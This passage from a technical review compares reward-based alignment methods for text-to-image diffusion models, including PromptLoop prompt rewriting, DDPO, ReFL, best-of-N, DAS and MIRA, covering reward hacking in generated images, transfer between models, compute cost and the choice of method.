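The policy trained with Stable Diffusion 1.5 worked almost perfectly on SDXL, but the policy trained with SDXL lost a third of its gain on Stable Diffusion 1.5. One possible reason is that Stable Diffusion 1.5 needs longer, more explicit prompts than SDXL, and training with SDXL never required the policy to write them.

Both policies also raised the scores of two flow-matching models they weren't trained on. FLUX.1 Dev went from 1.00 to 1.25 with the SDXL policy and 1.26 with the other. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large went from 1.08 to 1.25 with the SDXL policy and 1.24 with the other. Nobody trained a policy directly on either model for comparison, so it is unknown how much of the gain from direct training the transferred policies keep. HPSv2 stayed within 0.001 of its starting value in all four tests.

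This strongly supports the claim that PromptLoop transfers. It adds no evidence on whether weight tuning does, because no experiment in the preprint moves a DDPO or ReFL update from one model to another.

There may also be a way to reuse a reinforcement-learning gain without moving any weights. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) starts from the same complaint as Lee and Ye, that a developer must repeat the run for every model, reward and version. Its method uses the untuned and tuned versions of a weaker flow-matching model to steer a stronger one during sampling. The idea follows from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, which rearranges to

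$$\frac{r(x)}{\beta}=\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}+\log Z.$$

The log-ratio between the two versions therefore contains the reward, up to a constant. It also contains the reward's flaws, so a pair affected by reward hacking would pass those flaws on.

### Combination with weight tuning

Lee and Ye also ran PromptLoop on two models whose weights other methods had already tuned: Stable Diffusion 1.5 after DDPO on ImageReward, and SDXL after Diffusion-DPO, which applies direct preference optimisation to a diffusion model. The table gives gains in ImageReward over the untuned model.

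| Diffusion model | Weight tuning | Tuning alone | PromptLoop alone | Both | Both, as a share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DDPO | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 84% |
| SDXL | Diffusion-DPO | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 89% |

These results are as good for DDPO as for PromptLoop, because they show that the two work together. Lee and Ye's table is therefore a counterexample to the claim in their abstract that models tuned by reinforcement learning are often hard to combine with other methods.

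This counterexample is narrow because DDPO and PromptLoop were both trained on ImageReward. The test shows that the two methods together can raise that score more than either can alone, but not that a model can keep its counting skill while a prompt policy improves its spelling. PromptLoop is also easier to combine with earlier training than a second round of weight training would be, because it can't overwrite what the weights learned in the first round.

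The combination showed no sign of harm on Stable Diffusion 1.5 as measured by HPSv2, which none of these ImageReward runs trained on. HPSv2 rose from 0.2726 with DDPO alone to 0.2742 with both. On SDXL it fell slightly, from 0.2868 to 0.2862.

### Does rewriting prompts prevent reward hacking?

The strongest evidence for Lee and Ye's claim comes from ReFL, the reward-gradient method. On SDXL, ReFL raised ImageReward from 0.7244 to 1.0119 but lowered HPSv2 from 0.2805 to 0.2740. PromptLoop reached a higher ImageReward, 1.0948, and left HPSv2 at 0.2807. ReFL's drop in HPSv2 matters despite its small size, because it is about as large as the rise that Diffusion-DPO produced on the same model.

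The rest of the evidence is largely visual. Lee and Ye point to sample images in which ReFL appears to exploit the reward, and write that HPS and aesthetic scores did not clearly reflect the damage. Readers can inspect the samples, but Lee and Ye selected them, and no human study supports their interpretation.

By contrast, DDPO, which tunes the weights, improved the held-out metric, HPSv2, about twice as much as PromptLoop did. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DDPO raised HPSv2 from 0.2678 to 0.2726, while PromptLoop raised it to 0.2701. Their ImageReward scores were close, at 0.605 for DDPO and 0.632 for PromptLoop. The evidence of hacking therefore applies to ReFL and should not be extended to policy-gradient training in general.

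PromptLoop scored higher than DDPO, 0.725 to 0.693, when a vision-language model rated the images. But the rater was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and Lee and Ye trained their policy from the same model, so it may give higher scores to images made from the kind of prompt it would write.

Lee and Ye reported the DDPO and ReFL checkpoints whose rewards matched PromptLoop's. This is the right way to compare side effects, but the tables don't show how much higher weight tuning could have raised the rewards. They therefore can't support a claim that PromptLoop reaches rewards as high as weight tuning does.

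Changing the prompt should still produce fewer exploits than changing the weights, because a frozen model cannot learn the noise and ripples that weight changes caused in He and colleagues' GenEval run. Other exploits are still possible with prompts alone. In Black and colleagues' counting experiment, the model learned to write the number on the picture, and a prompt policy could get the same result by prompting for a caption.

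A policy can also add things the user didn't want. In one of Lee and Ye's examples, a prompt for a corgi on a beach had gained a colourful straw hat and palm trees by the last rewrite. Scoring against the original prompt should discourage changes that contradict it, but not additions that are consistent with it, such as palm trees. For prompts that test specific objects, such as "a photo of three oranges", Lee and Ye told the policy to leave the prompt unchanged if possible and added a judge that penalised unrequested objects.

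### Rewriting the prompt once

Most earlier prompt policies write a single new prompt before generation starts. *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) first trains a language model, Promptist, to imitate hand-engineered prompts. It then applies reinforcement learning, scoring images on aesthetics and on how well they match the user's intention. The paper reports that reinforcement learning helped more than imitation, especially on unfamiliar kinds of request.

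*Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) writes out a reward of this type. For a user's prompt $x$ and a rewritten prompt $y$, with images $i_x$ and $i_y$, it is the average of

$$g_{\mathrm{aes}}(i_y)-g_{\mathrm{aes}}(i_x)+r_{\mathrm{rel}}(x,i_y),$$

where $g_{\mathrm{aes}}$ is the LAION aesthetic score and $r_{\mathrm{rel}}$ measures how relevant the new image is to the original prompt. Suppose someone asks for a horse and the policy adds "oil painting, dramatic light". If the aesthetic score rises from 5.4 to 6.1, the rewrite pays off as long as relevance drops by less than 0.7. A policy can thus profit from giving people a slightly worse match to their request.

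In *VisualPrompter*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise existing prompt engineering, though they credit it with improving style and aesthetics. Their system breaks the prompt into small units of meaning, adds detail to each and reassembles them to preserve the original content.

Training also includes a KL penalty on the rewritten prompts. It limits how far they move from the prompts the untrained language model would write, and therefore how far the images move from the ones that model's prompts would have produced. It doesn't keep the images close to what the user's own prompt would have produced.

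*RePrompt* (2025) has the language model reason about the scene before writing the prompt. GRPO then trains it on scores for realism, fit with the request and prompt structure. The paper describes the strategies the language model learns as specific to one image model, which casts some doubt on the idea that prompt policies naturally transfer. Lee and Ye's swaps are better evidence on this, and the loss in them ranged from 2% to 32%.

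Lee and Ye compared PromptLoop with a version of their own system that rewrites the prompt only once, which they label RePrompt although it omits the reasoning. On SDXL it scored 1.0148, achieving 78% of PromptLoop's gain. For many developers, that will be enough to justify the simpler method.

### Generating many images and keeping the best

The simplest way to use a reward without training is to draw $N$ images and keep the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one of them is right follows the formula given earlier for groups of training images. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium places objects correctly 24% of the time. If that rate were the same for every prompt, eight images would include a correct one 89% of the time.

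The real figure would be lower, because some prompts almost never succeed, even with extra images. Flow-GRPO got the same model to 99% with a single image per prompt. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Prompt Design for Inference-time Scaling in Text-to-Visual Generation*, also found that adding seeds or sampling steps soon stops helping. They attribute this plateau to leaving the prompt unchanged as the number of samples grows, so they revise it as they add samples.

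Keeping the best of $N$ images can also hack the reward, but only slowly as $N$ grows, because no image can become more than $N$ times as likely as it was. In the made-up example from the section on reward hacking, a strange picture with the highest proxy score appeared once in a thousand images. The user would receive it 5% of the time with $N=50$ and 63% of the time with $N=1{,}000$.

### Steering during denoising

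Particle methods spend more computation on promising candidates. They denoise a population of images together, estimate which are likely to get a high reward, copy those and drop the others. The estimates are poor early on. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that most half-finished paths provide little information about their final reward.

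Diffusion alignment as sampling, or DAS, is the method by Sunwoo Kim, Minkyu Kim and Dongmin Park (2025) that Lee and Ye cite in support of their three difficulties. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) explains how it works. The program starts several particles from pure noise and gives them equal weights. At each step it estimates the finished picture, follows the reward's gradient to shift the mean of the next step, and adjusts the weights to correct for errors in that shift. The influence of the reward starts at zero. With infinitely many particles, the weighted images would follow

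$$p(x_0)\propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0)\,e^{\lambda R(x_0)}.$$

This is the optimum of KL-penalised training with $\beta=1/\lambda$. DAS and reinforcement learning therefore have the same target distribution, and a flaw in the reward affects both equally. In the made-up example, perfect sampling with $\lambda=50$ would draw the strange picture 60% of the time, as would training with $\beta=0.02$. DAS can avoid the further damage that occurs when training drifts past the target or loses diversity, but it can't correct the target itself.

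### Optimising the noise

Noise optimisation adjusts the sampler's random noise instead of the model's weights. It generates an image, calculates how the reward would change with the noise, adjusts the noise to increase the reward, and repeats. This can find images that random sampling would almost never produce, but it can also lead to reward hacking within a single image.

*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) shows several cases of reward hacking with an earlier method, direct noise optimisation (DNO), which leaves the model's weights frozen. When the prompt was for a fly, optimising the aesthetic score removed the fly from the picture. A reward for dark images produced almost completely black ones, and a reward for small files produced a nearly blank image.

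DNO already penalises unusual noise. Zhai and colleagues argue that this can't work reliably, since a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different picture. Their method, MIRA, adds a penalty computed along the denoising path:

$$-r(x_0,c)+\beta\sum_t\sigma_t^2\Big(\|s(x_t\mid z_0,c)\|^2-\|s(x_t\mid z,c)\|^2\Big)$$

Here $z_0$ is the original noise, $z$ is the optimised noise, and $s$ is the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable according to the model.

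Zhai and colleagues derive the penalty as an upper bound on a KL divergence, but that interpretation is doubtful, and it is safer to treat the penalty as a heuristic and judge it by its results. In their experiments they optimise the noise at every step, so each setting of the noise yields exactly one image, and the KL divergence between two different single images is infinite. The penalty can also fall below zero, which an upper bound on a KL divergence cannot do. Zhai and colleagues attribute the small negative values they observed to sampling error.

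MIRA's results compare well with DNO's. Zhai and colleagues generated 900 images with the untuned model and measured how far each method's images had moved from them. The distance was 0.281 for DNO and 0.063 for MIRA. In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's images in 80% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the aesthetic reward, but in only 56% on SDXL with HPSv2.

MIRA also did about as well as weight tuning or better. GPT-4o chose its images over those of a DDPO model in 60% of comparisons on single-animal prompts (standard error 5 points). On prompts that paired an animal with an object, it chose MIRA's images in 55% of comparisons (standard error 6 points), which is indistinguishable from a tie.

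MIRA's advantage over simpler sampling methods is less clear. Zhai and colleagues gave MIRA the same running time as each rival on 45 animal prompts. With the aesthetic reward, MIRA beat the best of 50 images on 24 prompts and DAS on 17, and both results could be due to chance. It won far more often with the brightness and darkness rewards, but few people need a model to make images brighter or darker.

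### Cost and access

MIRA runs 50 rounds of 100 denoising steps for each image and backpropagates through every round. This takes more than 50 times the computation of sampling the image once, though Zhai and colleagues call the extra computation moderate. PromptLoop adds far less. An online summary of *PromptLoop* gives 15.0 seconds per SDXL image without prompt rewriting and 18.4 seconds with five rewrites. In the abstract, Lee and Ye call this overhead "practically negligible", which understates a 23% increase but is reasonable compared with the alternatives.

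Whether tuning the weights takes less compute than sampling more depends on how many images are needed. Suppose tuning takes 100 GPU-hours and generating an image takes 15 seconds. Generating 50 images and keeping the best adds 735 seconds of GPU time per image kept, so tuning uses less compute after about 490 kept images. A prompt policy needs its own training run, about three days on four A100 GPUs for PromptLoop, so it saves little compute at first. It saves more when the developer switches to another diffusion model and reuses the policy.

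| Approach | Extra cost per image | Access needed | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight tuning | None | The model's weights | The reward and the training run |
| One prompt rewrite | One call to a language model | The ability to send prompts | What the model can draw from some prompt |
| PromptLoop | About 23% on SDXL | Control of the prompt during denoising | The same, with up to five prompts per image |
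| Best of N | N − 1 more images | Finished images and a scorer | Rare images stay rare |
| DAS | Several images at once, 24 GB of memory for eight | The sampler and the reward's gradient | Too few particles, poor early estimates |
| MIRA | Over 50 times the sampling, 9 GB of memory | Gradients through the whole sampler | The strength of the penalty |

The developer's level of access to the model can determine which methods are available. Commercial interfaces usually accept one prompt and return one image, so the only usable methods in the table are a single prompt rewrite and best of N. PromptLoop requires changing the prompt during sampling, and its training also requires the partly denoised images.

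### When to choose which

Tuning the weights is better when the goal is fixed, the developer will generate many images, and the base model lacks the skill. Counting, position and spelling fit this description. None of the prompt or sampling methods here has shown a gain on position close to Flow-GRPO's.

Prompt rewriting suits goals that the base model can already meet with a well-written prompt, such as style, lighting and richer scenes. It also suits teams that often replace their image generator. A single rewrite is a sensible first step, and PromptLoop is an upgrade if the developer controls the sampler and the extra gain matters.

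Sampling methods make sense for a small number of valuable images, or when the reward is unknown until someone makes a request. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) gives the second reason for leaving the model unchanged, since nobody can train in advance on an unknown reward. If there is a reliable checker and the model succeeds at least occasionally, best of N is a good choice because it is so simple. DAS is worth the extra memory when successes are rarer and the reward is differentiable.

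Some methods fall between changing the sampling and changing the weights. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) searches for high-reward images during sampling, then trains the model to produce them directly, which moves the search computation into training. *HyperAlign* (2026) trains a second network that generates a small set of adapter weights for each input. Both change the weights the sampler uses, so a developer should apply the same held-out checks as after reinforcement learning.

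Lee and Ye measured gains from adding a prompt policy on top of DDPO, so a team that has already tuned its weights may still benefit from adding one. The team should score the combination on a metric that neither was trained on, because a prompt policy and a model trained on the same reward can both learn that reward's errors.
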